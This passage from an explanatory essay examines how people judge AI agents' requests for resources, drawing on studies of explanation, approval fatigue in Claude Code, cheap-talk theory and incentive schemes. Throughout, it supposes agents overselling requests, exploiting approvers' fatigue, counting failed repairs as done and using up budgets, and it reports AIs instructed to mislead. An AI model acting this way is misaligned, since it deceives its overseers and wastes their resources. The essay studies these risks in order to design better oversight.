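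In this task, as in a budget decision, no explanation could have proved the prediction right or wrong, because a short description of a student isn't enough to tell whether the student will pass.

### When explanations caught errors

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. One group of 20 saw only the answers, and the other groups also saw either the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the model's stated probability for each option.

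| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped readers agree with far more of the AI's right answers and recover from far more of its wrong ones. These readers were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but they still failed to recover from more than half of its errors.

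That last figure probably makes readers look a little worse than they were. To recover, a student had to reject the AI's answer and also pick the right one. An approver only has to say no, without knowing how to fix the program.

Cohen and colleagues found nothing comparable on visual puzzles, where people chose the picture that completes a pattern. Readers of a model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, but with 20 people in each group the differences weren't statistically significant. In a separate study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation increased their confidence, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

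### Can the reader check the steps?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. Its clearest example is a maze, where finding the way through may take a long time but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

This fits most of the results. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. The exam problems required knowledge that most of Palod's readers lacked. The visual puzzles fall in between, because everything was on the page but readers had to match sentences to shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this work may have made the explanations less useful.

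Ease of checking can't fully explain the difference, though. The experts' explanations concerned the same LSAT questions and should have been just as easy to check, yet they helped much less than the model's. Readers rated the model's explanations as clearer, which may be part of the reason. The LSAT and puzzle studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

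*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. People looked for known errors in answers that an AI had drawn from documents, using either the full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document, with comparable quality. People with the explanations were also fast, but they had nothing to check the answer against and accepted too many wrong answers.

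Readers also need a reason to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking became more worthwhile. Approvers have less reason to check small requests. If an approver's time costs $60 an hour, spending five minutes reading the log costs as much as the $5 extension.

Some claims also take expertise to check. "I have isolated the root cause" could take a programmer an hour to confirm, even with the log. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly note that in medicine, a layperson may find technical terms convincing while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. A budget holder who isn't a programmer is closer to the layperson, so detail that would help an expert catch a weak request may make it look stronger to them.

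### Trust without feedback

An approver who can't judge a single explanation might still learn over time which agents to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI. For the first four, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, to test how much people had learned from its track record. Half of the participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, and the other half never did.

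In the strictest version, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI then argued for a wrong answer, whatever its record. Without feedback, it persuaded 48% of people when it had been wrong four times in a row and 38% when it had been right four times. That difference could easily be chance, but people showed no sign of being warier of the AI with the bad record. With feedback, it persuaded 21% after four wrong answers and 67% after four right ones.

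In two earlier experiments, participants felt unsure about the question, and the AI argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Persuaded by AI with a perfect record | Persuaded by AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |

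Approvers usually resemble the unsure participants, because few approvers have a firm opinion about whether a particular repair will work. Even with feedback, an AI that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of the unsure participants.

Feedback can also lead people to trust an AI too much. When participants knew that the AI had been right four times, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they had felt sure of. An agent might likewise get a weak request approved because its earlier ones were sound.

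People were less easily persuaded by false arguments than by true ones. In the strictest version, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it during the first four questions when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Participants often resisted the false claims but still trusted the same AI just as much on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

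Participants who recognized a bad adviser couldn't tell why it was bad. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, the AI that was always wrong had been instructed to mislead, but participants rated mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely. An approver who notices that an agent's forecasts keep failing may also be unable to tell whether the agent is too optimistic or deliberately overselling.

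The three experiments may exaggerate how easily approvers would be persuaded, because nearly all the participants were students, they earned nothing for being right, and the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. But professional knowledge may not help approvers much, since participants who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were harder to persuade.

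### How many outcomes would an approver need?

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, affected by many other things, or absent. The same is true of feedback on resource requests. If an agent asks for more computing time to continue a literature search, the approver may never learn whether the agent found anything important in the extra hours.

A repair at least has a clear outcome, so an approver could count successes and failures. Suppose an agent always claims a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 30%. Each failure is 7/3 times as likely at a true chance of 30% as at 70%, and the reverse holds for each success. After a typical run of seven failures and three successes, the record favours 30% over 70% by (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. Ten outcomes are therefore enough to expose the agent, at an average loss of $20.

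A smaller exaggeration would take far longer to detect. If the agent claims 55% and the true figure is 45%, the approver needs about 170 outcomes for equally strong evidence, and would lose about $85 on average while collecting them. An approver who judges by memory, or who sees requests from many agents, may never notice the exaggeration.

A record of outcomes mainly shows a reviewer how much to trust an agent overall, not which request in a batch is weak. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each of their 20 decisions, and explanations still didn't make them more accurate. The AI was right most of the time, so participants could learn from the feedback that it was fairly reliable, but not which of its predictions to doubt.

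### The 97% approval rate in Claude Code

Participants in the experiments so far were at least trying to judge what they read, but approvers at work may barely read the requests they receive. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task.

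Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. That drop is steep, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people at different points, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

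Anthropic used these results to argue for automated review. In the same test, its "auto mode", which has another model review the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team users. Anthropic has an interest in an agent that works for hours without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than ordinary users do. But the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so ordinary users could do much better and still miss most of them.

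### What an approval rate can't show

The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence of carelessness than the results with planted commands. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands and 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one dangerous command. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

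Someone has to know which commands were bad to tell these reviewers apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, because each one a user misses is direct evidence of weaker judgment. Similarly, an approval rate for budget requests doesn't show how well the approver judges them unless someone knows which requests were weak. An approver who grants 97% of an agent's requests may be doing the job well if the agent only asks when its case is good.

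Reviewers also approve some requests because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which even a careful user can't judge from the prompt. The same paper describes users who turn off prompts altogether because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

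### Habit or earned trust?

Habitual approval means saying yes out of routine, without examining each request. It is hard to tell apart from trust an agent has earned, because both make approvals rise over time.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. The reviews came from 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share of code that reviewers approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

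Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. The AI's changes didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, it would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments.

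Reviewers' own accounts make habit a more believable explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when rushed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard such approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

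An agent could benefit from approvers' fatigue without attacking anyone. If approvers grant a larger share of requests late in the day, an agent that learns from approvals could learn to ask then.

### Permission prompts and resource requests

Resource requests differ from permission prompts in ways that should make approvers more careful. A permission prompt typically shows a single line of code and interrupts someone during other work, perhaps a hundred times a day. A request for more money comes less often and includes reasons and a price. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts for single commands as the least informative of the common designs for users, and reviews of whole plans as among the most informative.

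Requests for more money also differ from commands in how often approval is the right decision. Most commands are harmless, so a user who always says yes is nearly always right, and the main danger is a rare but large loss. An agent asks for more money after its first budget has run out, when the chance of success may well be below one half. Habitual approval then causes frequent small losses, which an approver may overlook even more easily than a deleted database.

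The 39% rejection rate for plans is probably a better guide to resource requests than the 3% for commands, because a plan, like a resource request, is an argued proposal that someone has to read. Users who approve nearly every command do reject some plans, but the rate doesn't measure whether they reject the right ones. Some may reject a plan simply because they want the work done another way.

The difference could shrink as agents become more common. A manager who approves one request a week can read it carefully. If 50 agents each ask for $5 twice a day, that manager gets 100 requests a day, and the justifications may start to look as routine as permission prompts.

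### A reviewer that doesn't read the explanation

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or other prose, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool output, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The set contained only 52 actions, and the change added tool output as well as prose, so the result doesn't show how much harm the explanations did on their own. Without either, the reviewer still missed 17% of those actions.

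Ignoring the agent's justification works less well for budgets. A reviewer can often tell from the command and the user's instructions that the agent shouldn't delete a database. Ramp's controllers also made decisions without the coding agent's own assessment, and most of them were no better than chance at predicting which repairs would succeed. An approver who ignores the justification is harder to mislead, but still needs another way to judge whether the repair is likely to work.

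## What is a written request worth once anyone can write a good one?

An approver who ignores an agent's justification loses any information in it. Economists have two main explanations of how a request from an interested party can be informative. In Michael Spence's signalling model, a good application is informative because able applicants find it easier to produce. In the cheap-talk model, writing takes no effort, and a request is informative only to the extent that the writer and the reader want the same thing.

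### When a good application costs something

Suppose approval is worth $3 to whoever asks for it. Each convincing page takes $1 worth of effort for someone with a strong case, who has the facts at hand, and $2 worth for someone with a weak case. If the approver grants only two-page requests, people with strong cases spend $2 and come out $1 ahead. People with weak cases would have to spend $4 to get $3, so they don't apply, and the approver can trust a two-page request without checking it.

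Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a page to 10 cents for a strong case and 11 cents for a weak one. Two pages would no longer deter anyone. The approver would have to demand 28 pages, which would cost $3.08 for a weak case and $2.80 for a strong one. Length would still separate the two groups, but people with strong cases would spend more than they did before AI, and the approver would have to read 28 pages. If AI made the two costs equal, no length would separate the groups.

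*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar result in a more general model. When imitation gets easier, able applicants must produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saves. In other cases, able and less able applicants submit the same thing and get the same assessment. In the model, able applicants can also set themselves apart with evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial.

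### Why an agent can't credibly ask for exactly what it needs

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied messages that are free to send and that the reader can't check. They showed that a sender whose interests differ from the reader's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that the reader does better when the two have closer interests.

Suppose agents share a pool of computing power. Each task needs some fraction of the pool, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely, and only the agent knows how much its task needs. The approver wants to grant exactly that amount, while the agent wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

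Exact figures won't work here. If the approver believed them, an agent that needs 0.3 would ask for 0.4. If the approver began subtracting 0.1, the agent would ask for 0.5, and so on.

But the approver can believe an agent that says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The approver grants 0.15, the average need in that range, to an agent that says "below 0.3", and 0.65 to one that says "above 0.3". An agent that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both grants, so it is indifferent between the two messages. An agent that needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is much closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below 0.3". An agent that needs 0.4 wants 0.5 and truthfully says "above 0.3". Agents with small needs can't get slightly more by lying. They stay honest because a lie would get them 0.65, which is further from what they want than 0.15 is.

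A third message wouldn't be credible. An agent whose need falls on the boundary between two ranges has to be indifferent between their grants. Because the agent wants 0.1 more than it needs, each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it (four times the bias). Two ranges with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1. With three ranges, even if the first had no length, the others would have lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole pool.

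A larger bias leaves less room. If the agent wants b more than it needs, the lower of two ranges has length

0.5 − 2b,

which shrinks to nothing when b reaches 0.25. From there on, every agent would send whichever message brought the larger grant. The approver therefore learns nothing and grants everyone 0.5.

The figures below come from the general formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026). The last column shows how much the messages reduce the approver's average squared error compared with granting everyone 0.5.

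| Extra share the agent wants | Credible messages | Grants | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | What the task needs | 100% |
| 0.05 | Three | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.15 or 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Two | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.5 | 0% |

The agent loses from its own bias too. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.041. If it could commit to stating its exact need, it would always get 0.1 less than it wants, but its loss would be only 0.01. It would therefore prefer to give up the chance to exaggerate, if the approver could be sure that it had.

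These figures are also the best case. The theory allows a worse outcome, in which the approver ignores every message, agents therefore have no reason to make their messages informative, and the approver is right to ignore them.

### A bias that changes with the budget

The gap between what an agent wants and what its funder wants to give may change over time. Jain and Roy apply their model to government agencies, which want bigger budgets than the treasury wants to give them, especially when the economy is doing well. An agency's account of its own needs is therefore least credible in good times.

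Suppose agents want an extra 0.05 when the pool is nearly empty and an extra 0.25 when it is nearly full, and each happens half the time. If agents can see how full the pool is, their messages remove 81% of the approver's error when the pool is nearly empty and none when it is nearly full, or about 40% on average. If they can't see it, they act on their average bias of 0.15, and their messages remove 48%. So an approver may learn more by not telling agents how much money is left, but Jain and Roy find that blurring such information is best in about four in ten of the cases they calculated.

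### What if the approver doesn't know the bias?

The cheap-talk model assumes that the approver knows how much extra the agent wants. Under this assumption, the agent's bias gives the approver less information about each task but doesn't lead the approver to grant too much on average. For example, the tasks that get 0.15 need 0.15 on average.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani point out in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (2007) that this fits real advice poorly. For example, financial analysts' recommendations tend to be too optimistic, and some investors believe them.

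A credulous approver grants whatever the agent asks for, up to the whole pool. With a bias of 0.1, the agent asks for 0.1 more than it needs. The approver almost always grants too much, but removes 89% of the error, compared with 63% for the approver who knows the bias. The credulous approver does better because the agent still reveals its need precisely. With a bias of 0.4, though, the credulous approver's average squared error is 0.117, worse than the 0.083 from ignoring every request. An approver who doesn't know the bias therefore can't tell whether credulity is a good policy.

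An agent may not know what kind of approver it faces either. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) shows that the agent will then inflate its request by its bias, meaning the extra amount it wants beyond what it needs, divided by the share of approvers who are credulous. Suppose that tasks can need any amount of money, that the agent wants $10 more than it needs, and that half of all approvers are credulous. The agent asks for $20 more than it needs. Credulous approvers grant the full request, while the others subtract $20 and grant exactly what the task needs. The average grant is therefore $10 above the need, which is what the agent wants.

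If training made half of the credulous approvers wary, the agent would ask for $40 too much, and the remaining credulous approvers would overpay by twice as much as before. Wary approvers can also lose information when the budget has an upper limit. An agent that needs 95% of a pool can't ask for 115%, so the largest requests bunch near the top and no longer reveal exact needs. With fewer credulous approvers, agents inflate their requests more and more requests reach the limit. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating credulous readers can leave everyone with less information, but reducing the sender's bias doesn't have this drawback.

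### Freelancers with a button that writes proposals

The best field evidence on what AI does to written applications comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, most paying $250 or less, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, on a scale from 0 to 18, and measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the post and the application.

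Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Freelancers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and those hired with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Applicants spent only a minute and a half on a proposal on average.

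In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. By spring 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would do the job well. Proposals written with the button scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the more tailored button-written proposals had taken less time. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long each one had taken.

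Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer tell much about an applicant from a high score.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated how hiring would change if employers could no longer learn anything from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The able freelancers lost work because they tended to have higher costs and couldn't compete on price alone. Employers lost almost nothing, since they got weaker workers but paid less.

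These effects are simulated. Galdin and Silbert had to infer ability from freelancers' prices and effort, and real employers still gave proposals some weight. The share of jobs completed stayed at about 99% of its earlier level, which is hard to reconcile with a large drop in the quality of hired workers, although AI may have helped weaker freelancers complete the jobs.

### The cost to people who wrote their own

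In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications on the same site from the months around the button's launch. They measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. Access to the button made letters more tailored, and people who had written generic letters gained the most.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who tailored their letters by hand probably got less credit too, because employers couldn't see who had used AI.

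Employers adjusted within the first month. Those who had hired recently reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers by just over a quarter. When choosing whom to contact, employers also gave 22% more weight to freelancers' reputation scores, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, pay or job completion, though they followed the market for only five months after the launch.

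Both studies used data from one website, so they confirm each other less strongly than results from two separate markets would. *Labor market signals* (2026) adds two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, tailored letters lost value even when the applicant hadn't used the button. The results may differ because recruiters in the experiments could tell which letters people had written themselves.

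### Do AI-written grant proposals win more money?

A grant proposal is closer to a resource request than a cover letter is, because it asks for money to do specific work. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals from two large American universities, including those that were not funded. These had gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. The researchers estimated AI use from the words in each abstract and compared proposals by the same scientist.

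At the NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. At the NSF, there was no significant difference.

Qian and colleagues describe the NIH result as an association, not a cause, and the study doesn't show that fluent prose misled reviewers. Comparing each scientist only with themselves removes fixed differences in talent, but scientists may use AI more on the proposals they care about most, and those may be better in other ways.

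Even if AI did cause the extra success, it may have done so by making good ideas easier for reviewers to follow. It may also have changed the ideas themselves. Proposals with heavier AI use were closer in content to work that the agency had recently funded. Style alone doesn't explain this similarity, because rewriting old abstracts with AI hardly changed how distinctive they were. Reviewers who prefer familiar projects could have understood these proposals perfectly well and liked them.

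To show that reviewers were misled, researchers would need evidence that the funded projects turned out worse than the reviewers expected. The little available evidence points the other way. NIH projects with heavier AI use produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though not more highly cited ones. The extra papers are weak evidence of quality, since a scientist who uses AI to write proposals may well use it to write papers too.

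Measuring AI use from wording is also unreliable. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, found that words typical of AI became 27% to 54% more common in funded abstracts at three agencies after ChatGPT's release. At two of the agencies, use of these words has since fallen well below its peak. Naser warns that the drop may only mean that newer models write differently or people have learned to avoid those words. Qian and colleagues trained their detector on text from GPT-3.5, so it may miss some AI use in later proposals. Naser's data cover only successful proposals, so they can't show whether AI helped anyone win.

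### What carries over to agents

The collapse on Freelancer.com can't happen to agents in the same way, because writing never took them much effort. An agent can write a detailed, well-organized request in seconds whether the repair has a 30% or a 70% chance of working. Both requests take the same effort, so by Spence's reasoning a polished one was never a signal. A thorough request also doesn't show that the agent worked hard on the task, the way a tailored proposal once showed a freelancer's effort.

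Approvers may still treat a careful request as a sign that the requester has done the work. A manager who has spent years reading colleagues' requests has learned to do this, often correctly. Employers on Freelancer.com quickly dropped a similar habit, but they had just watched the site introduce the button, and most could see dozens of polished proposals side by side. An approver who reads one agent's request at a time has neither clue that polished writing has become easy to produce.

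The discount on honest writers does carry over to AI agents. Suppose 100 agents each ask for $5 to finish a repair that is worth $10 if it works. Forty of the repairs have a 70% chance of working and 60 have a 30% chance, but every agent claims 70%. The average chance is 46%, so each $5 grant would return only $4.60 on average, and an approver who knows the mix but can't tell the requests apart should refuse them all. The approver then turns down the 40 agents who told the truth and misses an expected total gain of $80 from their repairs.

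Employers responded by relying more on reputation. Approvers could do the same with an agent's record, although a new agent won't have one. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Tuck, Galdin's business school, suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. An approver could similarly fund a small part of a repair first.

The cheap-talk model fits agents better because it assumes that writing is free. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight language models in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They told each model the true number, how much more than that number it should want, and how its payoff worked, then asked it to write a message to the decision-maker. The setup matched the pool example, with biases from 0 to 0.12.

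Seven of the eight models usually reported the truth plus their own bias, much as an agent that needed 0.3 and wanted 0.1 extra might ask for 0.4. (The eighth often gave answers in the wrong format.) At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth, so the messages were far more informative than the theory allows. Telling the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

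The two strongest models could be vague when instructed. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, these two stated a correct range in 65% to 99% of messages, but no model adopted this strategy unprompted. Vagueness wouldn't have helped them, because the decision-maker was a statistical program that had already learned to correct for each model's exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues don't claim to know what the models would do if vagueness did help. Nor had anyone trained these models on the results of their messages, as a developer would by rewarding approvals. The researchers cite earlier simulations in which agents that learned by playing the game tended to become less informative as their bias grew.

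The models' behaviour is reassuring only to an approver who knows their bias. An approver who takes 0.4 at face value grants the extra 0.1. The researchers set the bias, but a real agent's bias comes from its training and instructions, which an approver may never have seen.

A real agent's bias may also be much larger than 0.12. In the pool example, an agent that needs 0.2 tells the truth because 0.65 would be too much for it. But if training rewards an agent for finished tasks and ignores the resources they use, no grant is too large for it, and it has no reason to send any message except the one that gets the largest grant.

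The same is true when the approver can only say yes or no. Suppose 1,000 repairs have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If agents gain from every approval, they ask for all 1,000 extensions, and an approver who grants them all breaks even on average. If the agents instead bear enough of the cost that they want an extension only when the chance of success is above 40%, they ask for 600, and an approver who grants every one gains $1,200 out of a possible $1,250. If they bear less of the cost and ask whenever the chance is above 10%, the gain falls to $450. The approver can learn from an agent's decision to ask, and how much depends on what a failed repair costs the agent.

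## Can rewards be designed so that an honest request pays best?

An agent that is penalized when a repair fails has a reason to request resources only when the repair is likely to work. Economists and accountants have studied rewards of this kind for decades, because managers, like AI agents, know more about their work than the people who fund it. In theory, several schemes give the agent the most reward for an honest request, but only if the approver knows what the agent gains from approval and can check its forecasts against the results.

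### Managers who pad their budgets

Budgetary slack is the difference between what a manager expects to achieve and the easier target the manager proposes. A manager who expects to sell 100 cars and budgets for 80 has built in 20% slack. In a cost budget, the manager asks for too much, such as $120 for a job that should cost $100. An agent that pads a resource request does much the same thing.

*Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) reports an experiment in which pay strongly affected slack. Before each three-minute round of decoding numbers into letters, 104 accounting students set a budget for their output. Half earned $1.35 a round plus 5 cents for every unit above their budget, so a budget of zero paid best. The other half earned 10 cents for every unit they budgeted and 5 cents for every unit above that, but lost 15 cents for every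 unit they fell short. By the last round, the first group had 41.1% slack, compared with 3.6% for the second.

All the students had read that the company wanted accurate budgets. This may be why those with a reason to budget zero didn't budget that low. These students were also more likely than the others to call heavy slack unethical, although they had built far more slack into their own budgets. An agent's statement that overselling is wrong might be equally weak evidence that it doesn't oversell.

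Competition for money also affects how much people exaggerate. In Brüggen and Luft's (2011) *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts*, three people each proposed a project to someone who could fund one, two or all three. Misrepresentation was highest when there was money for two. This fits the idea that people weigh their discomfort about lying against the chance that the lie will win funding, which is lower when only one project can win. An agent trained on approvals may have no such discomfort, so it might exaggerate just as much when money is very short.

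### Weitzman's bonus for ambitious promises

The pay rule that nearly eliminated slack has the same form as one used in Soviet planning. Soviet factories used to earn bonuses for beating their targets, so managers argued for low targets. A reform that began in 1971 let factories choose their own targets and made the bonus depend on the target they chose. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what target a factory should choose under this system.

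Each extra unit the factory promises adds β to its bonus. Each unit it produces beyond its promise adds α, and each unit it falls short subtracts γ. The rates must satisfy α < β < γ so that a factory that knows exactly what it can produce does best by promising that amount. If it promises one unit less, it earns α instead of β on that unit, and if it promises one unit more, it gains β but loses γ.

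Usually the factory isn't sure. Suppose it considers adding one more unit to its promise. If it can deliver the unit, it gains β − α, because it would otherwise have earned α for producing the unit unannounced. If it can't, it loses γ − β. The factory should keep raising its promise until the expected gain and loss are equal. If q is the chance of falling short, that happens when

q × (γ − β) = (1 − q) × (β − α),

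which gives

q = (β − α) / (γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 5, q is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one quarter, so the factory's best promise is one it has a 75% chance of keeping. With the students' rates of 5, 10 and 15 cents, q is one half, so their best promise is one they would miss half the time.

Suppose an agent has a fixed budget for a large batch of repairs and expects to finish between 20 and 60 of them, every number equally likely. At rates of 1, 2 and 5 points, its average bonus depends on how many repairs it promises, as follows.

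| Repairs promised | Chance of falling short | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 60 points |
| 30 | 25% | 65 points |
| 40 | 50% | 60 points |
| 50 | 75% | 45 points |
| 60 | 100% | 20 points |

The agent should promise 30 repairs. An approver who knows the three rates can read that promise as "I have a 75% chance of finishing at least 30."

Weitzman also suggests using the scheme for contracts in which the buyer covers the costs, a version that fits resource requests directly. Suppose an agent loses 2 points for every dollar it requests, gets back 1 point for every dollar it doesn't spend, and loses 5 points for every dollar it overspends. If its costs are equally likely to be anything from $20 to $60, it should ask for $50, which leaves a one-in-four chance of overspending. Asking for more would lose it more points, on average, than the lower risk of overspending would save.

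The approver can choose how cautious the agent should be. If running out of money halfway would ruin the work, the approver could raise the penalty for overspending from 5 points to 9. The agent should then accept only a one-in-eight chance of overspending and ask for $55.

The scheme doesn't make an agent's estimates accurate. If the agent sincerely underestimates the resources it needs, as most models tested on this do, it will ask for too little. But the penalties would at least give its developer a signal to train on.

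Another difficulty is that the agent can affect the result. Weitzman points out that a factory will work harder to make up a shortfall if the extra effort costs less than the penalty. This helps the planners by making the factory's promises more reliable. But if an agent has promised 30 repairs, the easiest way to make up a shortfall may be to count a few repairs that don't work.

A good result can also make the next target harder, a problem Weitzman (1980) analyses in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. A manager who expects next year's target to be based on this year's output has a reason to hold back. The Soviet reform reduced this problem by fixing targets and rates for five years, but didn't eliminate it. Similarly, if an approver bases each budget on what the agent spent last time, an agent that learns across tasks may find it advantageous to use up its whole budget.

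The reform may not have worked well. Weitzman mentions early reports that some factories had trouble understanding the scheme and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that it didn't work in practice. According to Hobson and colleagues, such schemes are rare in market economies, although researchers often use them in experiments.

### Why a score for accuracy isn't enough

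Many resource requests depend on one forecast, such as the chance that a repair will work. The natural tool for this is a proper scoring rule, under which an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. A common one is the Brier score, which can be written as

1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the stated chance, and y is 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't.

An agent that reports a repair's true 30% chance of working scores 0.91 if the repair fails and 0.51 if it works, for an average of 0.79. If the agent reports 70% instead, its average falls to 0.63. The loss of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 exaggeration. In general, overstating the chance by d lowers the expected score by d².

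This is enough to make honesty pay if the score is all the agent gets. But suppose the approver grants every request that claims at least 50%, and approval itself is worth b to the agent. Let η be the weight on the accuracy score. An agent that overstates its chance by d to reach the cutoff gains b and loses ηd², so exaggerating pays whenever

b > ηd².

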